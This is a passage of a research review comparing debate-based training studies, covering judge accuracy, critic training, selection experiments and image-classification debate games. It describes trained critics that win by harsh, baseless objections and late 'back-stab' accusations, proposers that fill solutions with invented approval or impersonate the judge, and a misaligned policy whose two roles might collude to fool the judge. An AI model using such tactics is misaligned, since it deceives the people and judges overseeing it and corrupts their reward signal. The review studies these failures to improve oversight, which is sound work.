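Debate did not work in preliminary runs without the word limit. Critiques grew much longer, and the critic came to win on almost all questions because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, a correct solution earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the proposer has little to learn from.

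The critic also has the advantage of moving second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this because it forces the proposer to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution from the start, but they add that the critic's hacking does not inspire much confidence.

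Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 the critic grew more aggressive and could occasionally dominate. The same limits prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. It can say that a bound is unattainable in a hundred words, but may need more to explain a mistake deep in a long proof or a research plan. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to usually lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They found their limits by trial and error on tasks with an answer key. Without an answer key, a developer could notice a critic that won every debate, but would find it much harder to tell whether a particular limit had kept the judge's verdicts accurate.

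All the evidence comes from competition mathematics, so it does not show how debate training would work on tasks without an objective answer. The team suggests training on such tasks next and measuring the results with a stronger judge that is not used in training. This judge would have the same role as the gold reward model used by Gao and colleagues.

The judge was also closely related to the policy, with a similar architecture and training data. Goel and colleagues found that related models tend to miss the same errors, which could make the plain judge easier to hack and the critic less useful. A human judge, or a model from another family, might make different errors.

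Debate also depends on both players trying to win. The two roles here shared weights, and a policy that was already misaligned could have them cooperate to fool the judge. To avoid this, Kenton and colleagues rely on starting from a model that does not collude and on rewards that give each player an incentive to expose the other.

Training with debate needed more steps to reach its peak than training on a plain judge. With shared weights, what the policy learns as critic can interfere with what it learns as proposer, while separate weights would double the memory required. Two-player training is also more complicated to program and harder to keep stable.

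## A debate run in which answers improved while the judge got worse

In the Google DeepMind runs, a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and the proposer's answers also maintained their quality. Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) trained a proposer and a critic in much the same way on a smaller scale, but their judge became far less accurate during training while the proposer's answers kept improving.

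### Four rewards on MATH problems

The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, played both proposer and critic. It could write at most 768 tokens in each speech or round of private reasoning. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge.

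| Set-up | Who writes, in order | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Proposer | Judge |
| Two-turn debate | Proposer, critic | Judge |
| Four-turn debate | Proposer, critic, proposer, critic | Judge |
| RLVR | Proposer | The known answer |

Consultancy here means the judge reads only the proposer's solution, as in Kenton and colleagues' plain-judge runs. Wells and co-authors expected consultancy to give the lowest accuracy and RLVR the highest.

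The critic was free to call a solution correct. But the rewards were zero-sum, so it gained nothing by persuading the judge of that.

Each training step used 64 questions, with eight debates on each. The proposer's advantage in a debate was its reward minus its average reward across the eight debates on that question. The critic's advantage was calculated the same way from its own rewards.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

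Accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR, as Wells and co-authors had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four set-ups were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add little.

The judge did much worse in the four-turn debates. After the first 50 steps, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

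Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that a solution was incomplete and fell short of a proof. In the four-turn game, it also learned to tell the judge at first that the proposal appeared correct, then denounce it in the final speech. Wells and co-authors call this a "back-stab". The proposer has already used its rebuttal by then, so it can't answer the accusation.

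### How a proposer can learn from wrong verdicts

The proposer's reward matters only relative to its other attempts at the same question. If a harsher critic lowers every attempt's score by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, so the advantages don't change. More generally, training can still favour correct answers as long as they score higher than wrong ones.

Suppose the proposer makes four attempts at a question and three are correct. The table gives the chance that the judge accepts each attempt, with the advantage in brackets.

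| Attempt | Before the critic turns harsh | Harsh critic, ranking survives | Harsh critic, ranking breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.90 (+0.15) | 0.35 (+0.10) | 0.10 (−0.10) |
| B, correct | 0.85 (+0.10) | 0.30 (+0.05) | 0.15 (−0.05) |
| C, correct | 0.80 (+0.05) | 0.25 (0) | 0.20 (0) |
| D, wrong | 0.45 (−0.30) | 0.10 (−0.15) | 0.35 (+0.15) |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| $t-f$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

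In the last two columns, the judge is more likely to reject each attempt than accept it, even though three of the four are correct. Training pushes the proposer towards correct answers in one case and towards the wrong answer in the other. The judge could rank wrong solutions above correct ones if, for example, correct solutions showed more of their working and so gave the critic more to quibble with, while wrong ones were short and confident.

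A surviving ranking still has a cost. With GRPO, in the model that Rad and colleagues analysed, the share of wrong answers after $n$ steps eventually shrinks as

$$p\approx\frac{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}{\eta\,(t-f)\,n}.$$

The numerator divided by $t-f$ is about 0.89 for the rates in the first column ($t=0.85$, $f=0.45$) and about 2.29 for those in the second ($t=0.30$, $f=0.10$). The proposer would therefore need roughly 2.6 times as many steps at the second column's rates to reach the same low error rate.

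Learning can also nearly stop even when the judge still ranks correct answers above wrong ones on average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that true performance rises slowly when a policy's outputs all earn similar rewards, however accurate the reward model is. Suppose a judge gives each attempt a single yes-or-no verdict, and accepts 3% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones. In a group of four correct and four wrong attempts, it would reject all eight about 85% of the time, and the proposer would learn nothing from those groups.

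The ranking has to hold within each question, and the judge's overall figures can look good even when it doesn't. Suppose nine of ten attempts at an easy question are correct, but only one of ten at a hard question is. If the judge accepts 80% of attempts at the easy question and 20% at the hard one, regardless of whether they are correct, it can't tell right from wrong on either. But over both questions together it accepts 74% of correct attempts and 26% of wrong ones, so $t-f$ is 0.48, even though it is zero on each question.

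This also makes it harder to correct for a judge's errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) assumes that $t$ exceeds $f$, which is also Rad and colleagues' condition for learning. It estimates one pair of error rates for all questions from a small labelled sample, then adjusts the rewards. If the critic kept learning, that estimate would go out of date. The paper leaves estimating the rates for each question, or during training, to future work.

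### Whether the ranking explains the gains

Wells and co-authors offer a version of this explanation: a proposer does best by giving its best answer even when the judge is likely to reject it. This fits their results, but other causes could also have raised accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics under random rewards, so a gain under a poor judge may have little to do with the judge. The 768-token limit could also have contributed, because a model that learns to finish its reasoning within the limit will get more answers right without becoming better at mathematics.

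A run with random rewards would help separate these explanations. Measuring the correlation between reward and correctness among attempts at the same question during training would also help. Wells and co-authors used the overall correlation to choose their prompts before training.

They describe the results as "signs-of-life" and make no claim about which method is better. The plotted runs used a single random seed, although other experiments they ran gave consistent results. They estimate that 100 steps of four-turn debate cost about $250 and that repeating four set-ups three times could cost $3,000, even with this small model.

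The setup of the comparison with consultancy also favoured debate, because the team had spent more effort on the debate prompts and was to some extent aiming for a positive result. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, which needed separate testing, and the team had done little to improve the Llama judge's prompt. Some controls were missing, including a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains. These problems make debate's lead over consultancy tentative. The evidence for the critic's harsh style is firmer, because the style appeared with both judges and is visible in the transcripts.

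### A critic with no reason to be honest

Wells and co-authors mainly blame the rules of the debate. The critic always gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the proposal, and it gets no reward for being honest. It also speaks last in both the two-turn and four-turn debates.

They distinguish these rules from the starting conditions, which are the prompts and the model's initial weights. In their view, the rules determine which outcomes are possible and the starting conditions affect which of those a run reaches, though the prompts may matter less with enough training. This fits Kenton and colleagues' result with two critic prompts, where one prompt asked for honesty and the other for the strongest attack, and training led to the same behaviour.

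Tests on untrained models would miss such a problem because they measure how accurate the judge's verdicts are before the critic has learned what sways the judge.

Wells and co-authors suggest two repairs. The first is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless. But if the same judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, a critic that can convince the judge of a false objection may also be able to defend it. The second is to have both players write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last speech to the proposer's, but it could still save a new accusation for the end. Wells and co-authors don't know whether such repairs would make the game robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

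They also consider leaving the critic alone. A developer who will use only the proposer's first answer might accept dishonest criticism, as Kenton and colleagues do. But without an answer key, the developer would struggle to tell whether the judge was just harsh or had started to prefer wrong answers. In the example above, the average reward was 0.25 when the judge still preferred correct answers and 0.20 when it preferred wrong ones.

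### Easy problems or bad rules

Kenton and colleagues explain the contrast with their own study differently. They point out that before training, the Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems and judge most solutions to them. They think this led Wells and co-authors to handicap the model by shortening its reasoning. They also note that they used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all of the policy's weights.

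| | Wells and co-authors | Kenton and colleagues, main debate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH, largely mastered before training | Similar to AIME, about two-thirds solved at the start |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No word limit |
| Length of a critique | At most 768 tokens, or some 570 words | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic |
| Judge's verdicts | Much worse in four-turn debate with the weak judge | Stable for much longer than without a critic |
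| Proposer's answers | Improved throughout | Improved, then stayed near their peak |

Easy problems could plausibly encourage baseless criticism. If 95% of proposals are correct, then in 19 debates out of 20 the critic has no wrong answer to expose and can win only by misleading the judge. Most of what it learns comes from those debates. On harder problems, it can win more often by finding real errors. Neither team tested this mechanism, and Kenton and colleagues do not explain how an easy task would lead to judge hacking.

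Their own experiments suggest that the rules are a large part of the cause. Without word limits, their critic also came to dominate the judge, although the problems were hard and nobody had shortened the reasoning. Even with the limits, the critic persuaded their weakened judge by bluffing while answers improved, much as in the Llama runs. This behaviour therefore doesn't require an easy dataset.

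Speaking last can't be the whole explanation either, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, where the judge did much better. When they gave the proposer an extra turn at the end with the weakened judge, both the verdicts and the answers became more accurate. That supports the concern about the critic's final speech, but the extra turn also gave the judge more to read, so the change in order may not explain all of the improvement.

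Wells and co-authors' critic could write several times as much in each speech as the Google DeepMind critic, and in the four-turn game it spoke twice. This may explain some of the contrast between the studies. Wells and co-authors' runs with the Qwen judge suggest that a more capable judge delays the problem without removing it. Kenton and colleagues similarly conjecture in their blog post that, in training generally, strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They also suggest that a different protocol, or rules in the judge's prompt, might reduce the critic's hacking, which is close to Wells and co-authors' diagnosis.

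The two teams also measured the judge differently. Wells and co-authors report the share of verdicts that are right, which falls steeply when a judge starts rejecting more answers from a proposer that is usually correct. Suppose the proposer is right 90% of the time, and a harsh critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. The share of right verdicts drops from 88% to about 37%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues use, drops from 0.49 to 0.17. Both measures show a worse judge, but only the MCC shows that its verdicts still carry some information. The sizes of the declines in the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

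Results without training partly test the role of easy problems. By the conditions that Elasky and colleagues set out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic had almost no room to classify answers better than the Qwen judge did, which would explain why debate gave no clear advantage. The critic had more room to improve on the Llama judge, but that judge was susceptible to emotive language and seems not to have checked the critic's claims. Easy problems may therefore explain why debate did little for the strong judge, but not why the weak judge believed the critic.

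## Whether the critic has to be trained too

Both debate runs trained the critic along with the proposer, and both critics learned to bluff. A prompted critic with fixed weights would be simpler, because the whole batch could train the proposer and nobody would have to balance two learning players.

The theory of debate favours training the critic too. Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Arnesen and colleagues expected better debaters to lead to better verdicts, as long as they improved at refuting as quickly as at arguing. But they trained one model to play both sides, so their results do not show how much training the opponent added.

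In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment compared a prompted critic with an optimised one and found no measurable difference. They optimised by sampling many outputs from fixed models and selecting the ones that did best with the judge, without training either player.

### A tree of solutions and critiques

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. The judge reads a solution with one critique and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The judge's score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability it gives to "yes" and "no".

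The critic wants a low score and the proposer a high one. The calculation therefore starts with the critic:

1. For each solution, take the critic's best-of-$m$ choice, which favours the critiques that leave the lowest scores.
2. Average the scores under that choice. This gives the solution's value under attack.
3. Take the proposer's best-of-$n$ choice among the solutions, using those values.
4. Use the answer key to find the probability that the chosen solution is correct.

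Raising $n$ or $m$ puts more pressure on one player without changing the other. No new sampling is needed, because the chance of each choice follows from its rank. If $r$ is an output's rank among $N$, with the best ranked $N$, then best-of-$n$ picks it with probability

$$\left(\frac rN\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}N\right)^n .$$

Suppose $n=2$ and there are only two solutions, A (correct) and B (wrong), with two critiques of each. Draws can repeat, so the proposer picks the higher-valued solution three times out of four.

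| | Score of A, correct | Score of B, wrong | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | 25% |
| After the milder critique | 0.65 | 0.70 | – |
| After the harsher critique | 0.45 | 0.20 | – |
| Unoptimised critic (average) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 75% |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.50 | 0.325 | 75% |

The critic corrects the judge's mistake, but optimising it adds nothing because the average critique already gives A the higher score. Optimisation would matter if the damaging critique of B were less typical. If B scored 0.90 after the milder critique and 0.30 after the harsher one, its average would be 0.60 and the proposer would usually pick it. The best-of-2 critic would lower B's value to 0.45, and the proposer would usually pick A. A harsh but baseless critique of A could instead lead the proposer to pick B.

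A rebuttal adds another layer, in which the proposer writes 20 replies to each critique. The calculation then starts from the proposer's choice of reply. Adding this layer raises the number of calls to the debating models from 2,550 to about 52,500 per question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, those calls cost around $500 per question, while the judging cost about $3.

Earlier debate studies also used best-of-N, but they used it to make arguments more persuasive and measured the judge's accuracy. Gould and colleagues measured the accuracy of the selected solution, which is closer to the purpose of a training run.

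### The design

The main debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The judges were weaker open-weight models, and the main results use Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competition programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles than the one Elasky and colleagues used) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check). Gould and colleagues chose questions that Sonnet solved on more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

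The critic was prompted to attack every solution and never concede, so a judge could not gain by copying its opinion. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study may have gained that way.

### Results by domain

| | Selecting against the judge alone | With a critic | With a critic and a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rose, accuracy fell | Accuracy improved | Accuracy improved further |
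| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy improved | Accuracy improved further |
| miniF2F | Signs of judge hacking | Accuracy improved | Accuracy fell, win rate rose more |

Adding a critic therefore undid the harm caused by selecting against the judge alone. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only sometimes.

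The rebuttal results differ from those of Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals left the judge's labels unchanged but did not take this as evidence about training. On miniF2F, the rebuttals apparently made wrong proofs more convincing. Without running Lean, the judge had to decide whether a proof would pass, including whether the library theorems it cited existed. The proposer was told to defend its proof regardless.

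Longer debates also use more computation, which could have improved the answers without any criticism. As a control, Gould and colleagues gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This raised accuracy in all three domains. Debate still did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on miniF2F.

In another test, the LiveCodeBench judge reasoned before answering, and its score was the average of eight verdicts. This improved accuracy when the judge worked alone but otherwise changed little. So on LiveCodeBench, the critic did more than make up for the judge's lack of reasoning.

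### No measurable gain from a stronger critic

Selecting the harshest of ten critiques, instead of averaging over all ten, made almost no difference to accuracy in any domain. Optimising the rebuttals made no clear difference either. On LiveCodeBench, optimising the critic looked noisy or harmful without a rebuttal and mildly helpful with one, but the 95% intervals were too wide to tell whether the benefit was real.

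Gould and colleagues do not claim to have shown that critic optimisation is useless, and they give several reasons why their method could miss a small effect. When the proposer selects from only a few solutions, even a perfect critic can improve accuracy only by a limited amount. If 40% of solutions are correct, a perfect score raises best-of-2 accuracy to at most 64%. Mild selection of critiques also seldom changes which solution scores highest.

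Stronger selection can change the order more, but it makes the estimate noisier. With best-of-10 from a pool of 50, the five harshest critiques carry 65% of the weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as an average of ten critiques. The small number of questions adds uncertainty.

The average also hides differences between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. According to Gould and colleagues, the stronger critiques on those questions could work out an input that made the program fail. On one question where optimisation hurt, even the strongest critique could not find such an input. It made general objections to the search method, tried two sets of numbers and concluded that the program handled both.

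One of their successes is less reassuring on inspection. The problem asks how many steps a random walk on a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$ takes on average to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula that fitted the single sample answer and gives 6 for $N=2$ and $M=1$. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge gave the proposer's program a 59% chance of being right. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's score dropped to zero.

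The correct value is 5. One step takes the walk to the end of an arm, and it then needs four more steps on average to reach the other end. The strong critic had chosen an input that breaks the formula but had miscalculated the answer. The judge had no room to check the calculation because it had to reply with one word. It reached the right verdict, but a similar error in an attack on a correct program might also have persuaded it.

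### The conflict with the Google DeepMind result

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that training the critic with the proposer is essential. They infer this from preliminary training runs in which, they report, critics with frozen weights did no better than the plain judge and sometimes did worse. They give no figures for these runs. The frozen critics were models they called through an API, so they may also have differed from the trained critic in ability.

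Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic was better than none, but Kenton and colleagues did not, and this is the most direct disagreement between the two teams. The selection experiment is inconclusive about whether a trained critic is better than a fixed one.

Selection pressure is one possible explanation. Best-of-$n$ can make any output at most $n$ times as likely. If a solution that impersonates the judge appears once in a thousand attempts, best-of-10 can raise its frequency to no more than one in a hundred. In the Google DeepMind run without a critic, impersonation spread to almost every solution. A fixed critic might withstand the mild selection pressure of best-of-$n$ but fail once a policy has had thousands of training steps to find what the critic misses. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards.

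Gould and colleagues defend their method by noting that selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and was strong enough to produce judge hacking in some cases. The method also gets partial support from Gao and colleagues, who found a similar relation between the proxy score and the gold score under selection and under reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning moved less far along that curve for a given KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is at most about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, a formula that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also uses. The bound is 1.4 for best-of-10 and 2.0 for best-of-20. Gould and colleagues therefore expect the direction of their curves to carry over to training better than the final accuracies, but they acknowledge that the correspondence between selection and training is less simple with two players.

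*Learning across questions* could make the difference larger. A trained policy can develop a trick on one question and use it on the next, which the tree cannot do because it treats every question separately. Kenton and colleagues found that habits that fool a judge carry over easily to new questions. A frozen critic, like a frozen judge, has the same blind spots on every question, but a critic that keeps learning could in principle respond to a new trick.

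Optimising the Arcadia critic may have achieved so little because the critic could not reason privately. Gould and colleagues turned off Sonnet's reasoning to save money, so the critic had to work through possible errors in the same text that the judge would read. It often announced several flaws, withdrew them and then found a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it. The trained Google DeepMind critic could search privately at any length and then write only its best objection. This does not explain, however, why a fixed critic helped in the Arcadia experiment but not in Google DeepMind's.

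Differences between the tasks explain that better. A critic can refute a program with one failing input and a puzzle answer with one wrong cell. In the Google DeepMind maths problems, a flaw in the reasoning does not prove that the final answer is wrong. A prompted critic may be enough when one checkable fact can show that an answer is wrong, but the critic may need training when the judge has to follow a longer argument.

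The programming tasks also gave the proposer fewer ways to persuade, because it was instructed to write a program with no text after it. The Google DeepMind proposer, in contrast, wrote a full solution and learned to fill it with invented approval.

### Averaging many critiques

A follow-up comment under the Arcadia Alignment post suggests another explanation. It distinguishes averaging over extra critiques and rebuttals to get a steadier score from searching them for the most effective attack or defence. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had a minimal effect except on LiveCodeBench with both a critic and a rebuttal.

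The "unoptimised" critic in the tree was already strong because it contributed the average effect of 50 critiques. In the main Google DeepMind debate runs, each solution received one critique at a time, and all eight of the judge's votes depended on that critique.

For example, suppose a correct solution scores 0.55 on average and a wrong one 0.45, but each score varies from critique to critique with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correct solution scores higher about 64% of the time with one critique each, and more than 99% of the time when the scores are averaged over 50 critiques each.

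Training also averages over many solutions and steps, so this noise should slow learning without reversing it. The noise could explain a weak result from a frozen critic in a short run, but a result worse than the plain judge's probably has another cause.

### What selection can predict about training

Gould and colleagues present their method as a way to test debate rules before paying for a training run. They regard success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for the rules to work in training.

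Success in selection may not carry over to training, because selection uses only the order of the scores, whereas training can nearly stall when a harsh critic leaves every score close to zero. In a related result, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in training than a less accurate one. The debate rule that does best under selection could therefore differ from the one that does best under training.

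A rule may well also work in training without succeeding under selection. Selection can only find critiques that the starting model already writes reasonably often. If a critic has to learn a new way to explain errors, the benefit of training it will not appear in the tree. A failed test would then lead a developer to reject a rule that might have worked.

Selection is more informative when it reveals a problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, warns that a larger N can worsen reward hacking because outputs that exploit a flawed scorer become easier to find. If selecting from ten samples lowers accuracy, a long training run against the same judge is clearly risky.

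### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would train the same proposer against the same judge with different critics:

| Critic | What the run would test |
|---|---|
| None | The plain-judge baseline |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | Whether a prompted critic is enough |
| Frozen critic from the end of an earlier debate run | Whether a skilled critic is enough, without further learning |
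| Critic trained alongside the proposer, with separate weights | Whether the critic must keep adapting |
| Critic trained alongside the proposer, with shared weights | Whether practising criticism also changes the proposer |

The last two need separate runs because the Google DeepMind proposer and critic were the same model. Learning to find errors in other solutions may have taught it to avoid them in its own, or may have interfered with its ability to do mathematics. Freezing the critic removes either effect, but also removes the critic's ability to adapt.

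The runs would need the same learning rate, amount of proposer training, word limits and number of critiques per solution. They would also need to continue well past the plain judge's peak, since a frozen critic might do well early and fail later. The comparison would need several repeats, because debate's lead over the plain judge at Google DeepMind was only about two points at the peak. Running it on both code and mathematics would show how much the result depends on the task.

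Gould and colleagues plan to compare their selection method with full training runs. Neither team appears to have published a direct comparison of frozen and trained critics as of early October 2026.

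## Changing the rules of the game and training the judge

In their debate runs, Google DeepMind and Wells et al. kept the judge frozen and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected an answer. A developer could instead train the judge or reward the critic for something else. These changes might matter because the original theory of debate assumes a judge without the weaknesses that the players exploited in those runs.

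### The promise of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In one of their examples, a player recommends Bali for a holiday. The other objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If both players argue as well as possible, the judge can settle the question from the one line of argument they pursue, without hearing every argument about Bali.

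In the mathematical version, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Each extra turn lets this judge settle harder problems.

| What happens before the verdict | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P: problems it can solve by itself |
| One player gives an answer with evidence | NP: problems whose solutions it can check |
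| A second player replies | $\Sigma_2P$: problems where the evidence must survive every possible reply |
| The players alternate for a polynomial number of turns | PSPACE: problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes |

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She must also say how many are below 50 and how many are above, and her two figures must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her figures is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in two and gives a count for each half, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether that last number is prime. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds.

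The proof assumes both players have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on tests of debate without that power, using human players and judges. They found that a dishonest player could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution.

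*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both players know from a quick test that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which.

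Both the promise and the problem concern a judge that lacks only computing power. It may be too slow to solve the question itself, but it always judges the last small step correctly. The frozen language models used as judges in the training runs also had biases, such as believing long critiques or made-up approval. A critic might help such a judge handle harder problems, as in the theory, or might only stop the proposer from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

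### An image game with perfect players

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a toy task that needs no language. Their judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. They compared debate only with random pixels, so the experiment could not show whether adding an opponent improves on a lone adviser.

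In an experiment published in August 2026, researchers rebuilt the game to make that comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. The images came from three collections of ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which all ten classes have the same average and the same correlations between pixels, so a simple linear classifier can do no better than chance.

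In consultancy, the adviser names a class and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, the proposer names a class, then the proposer and a critic take turns revealing cells. The proposer tries to get the judge to give that class a high probability, and the critic tries to get a low one.

For the frozen judge, a program found the best play exactly by checking all 58,905 ways to choose four cells. In debate, it used *minimax*, which works backwards from every possible ending to find each player's best move. The results therefore don't depend on whether training found a good strategy.

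The main measure is the accuracy of the proposer's class, which is the equivalent of the answer a user would receive.

### A dial for optimisation pressure

The experimenters varied the players' strength with a *quantiliser*, which ranks the available moves and picks one at random from the top $k$. It always picks the top-ranked move when $k=1$, and reveals cells at random when $k$ covers every move. Like best-of-N sampling, a quantiliser limits how much more likely a rare but effective trick can become.

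Suppose the image is a 4. Across all choices of cells, the judge gives "4" an average probability of 0.5 and "9" an average of 0.2. But one unusual choice makes the judge 99% sure of "9", while the best choice for "4" makes it only 97% sure of "4". An adviser at full strength calls the image a 9. An adviser that must reveal cells at random does better by calling the image a 4, because it can't rely on the unusual choice.

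The weakest adviser therefore names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 views, which takes no skill at choosing evidence. The table gives the percentage of images for which the proposer named the right class when the judge was frozen.

| Images | Random evidence | Consultancy at full strength | Four-turn debate at full strength | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
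| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

Accuracy with a lone adviser (consultancy) fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points as the adviser grew stronger. Accuracy with debate stayed roughly flat and finished between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above accuracy with random evidence. At full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images, by up to 22.9 points.

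But debate was hardly better than choosing cells at random. Even at the best setting of the dial, with equally strong players, it beat random evidence by less than one point on four of the six sets and by at most 2.9 points on the other two. With ideally chosen cells, the same judge would have come within 2.3 points of the whole-image classifier on every set, so there was plenty of room to do better.

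The experimenters conclude that the critic acted mostly as a regulariser, limiting how far the proposer could exploit the judge. A lone adviser chooses all four cells and can assemble a misleading view, whereas in debate the critic chooses two of them and can spoil that view. This protects the judge but adds little to what the judge could learn from random evidence.

Strengthening only the critic made the proposer's class slightly more accurate on nearly all the sets, but made the judge's classifications worse. Wells and co-authors saw a similar difference between answers and verdicts with language models.

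### Three ways to pay a critic

The debate with the frozen judge used a pure critic, which attacks the proposer's class without naming another, much as in the language-model runs. Criticism is easy under this rule because the critic never has to defend an alternative, and the judge can end up with too little confidence in good answers.

The experimenters tried two other rules when they trained the judge. In one, the critic names a class immediately after the proposer, and the proposer's payoff is the probability the judge gives the proposer's class minus the probability it gives the critic's. In the other, the payoff is the same, but the critic names a class only after all four cells are visible.

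The table shows what a proposer that named "4" would receive at two possible endings. The critic receives the negative of each figure.

| Rule | Judge gives "4" 0.6 and "9" 0.3 | Judge gives "4" 0.3 and "9" 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure critic | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Critic named "9" at the start | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Critic named "4" at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Critic names its class at the end | 0 | −0.3 |

The third row shows a flaw in early commitment. If "4" is likely to beat any rival, the critic's best move is to name "4" too. The payoff is then zero whatever the cells show, so neither player has a reason to reveal anything useful. If the critic commits at the end, the proposer still needs evidence that puts "4" ahead, and the critic needs evidence for some other class. The critic then moves last, but that move only names a class, so it can't introduce a new accusation.

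The flaw appeared when the judge could see the cells but not the players' claims. On MNIST with early commitment, the judge was right only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than an ordinary judge shown random cells. In two-turn games, it was right 88% of the time with late commitment and 92% with a pure critic. Late commitment fixes a fault in early commitment, and the experimenters recommend it for language models, but their figures do not show that it beats a pure critic.

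### A judge trained on the game

To train a judge, the experimenters let the players find their best moves against the current judge, showed it the resulting cells, and corrected it with the true class. The players then adapted to the updated judge. In the more realistic version, the judge also saw the players' claims. The table gives the proposer's accuracy.

| Game | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
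|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Two-turn debate, pure critic | 93.4 | 75.4 |
| Two-turn debate, early commitment | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| Two-turn debate, late commitment | 94.1 | 75.5 |
| Four-turn debate, all three rules | 88.3–88.9 | 65.5–67.5 |

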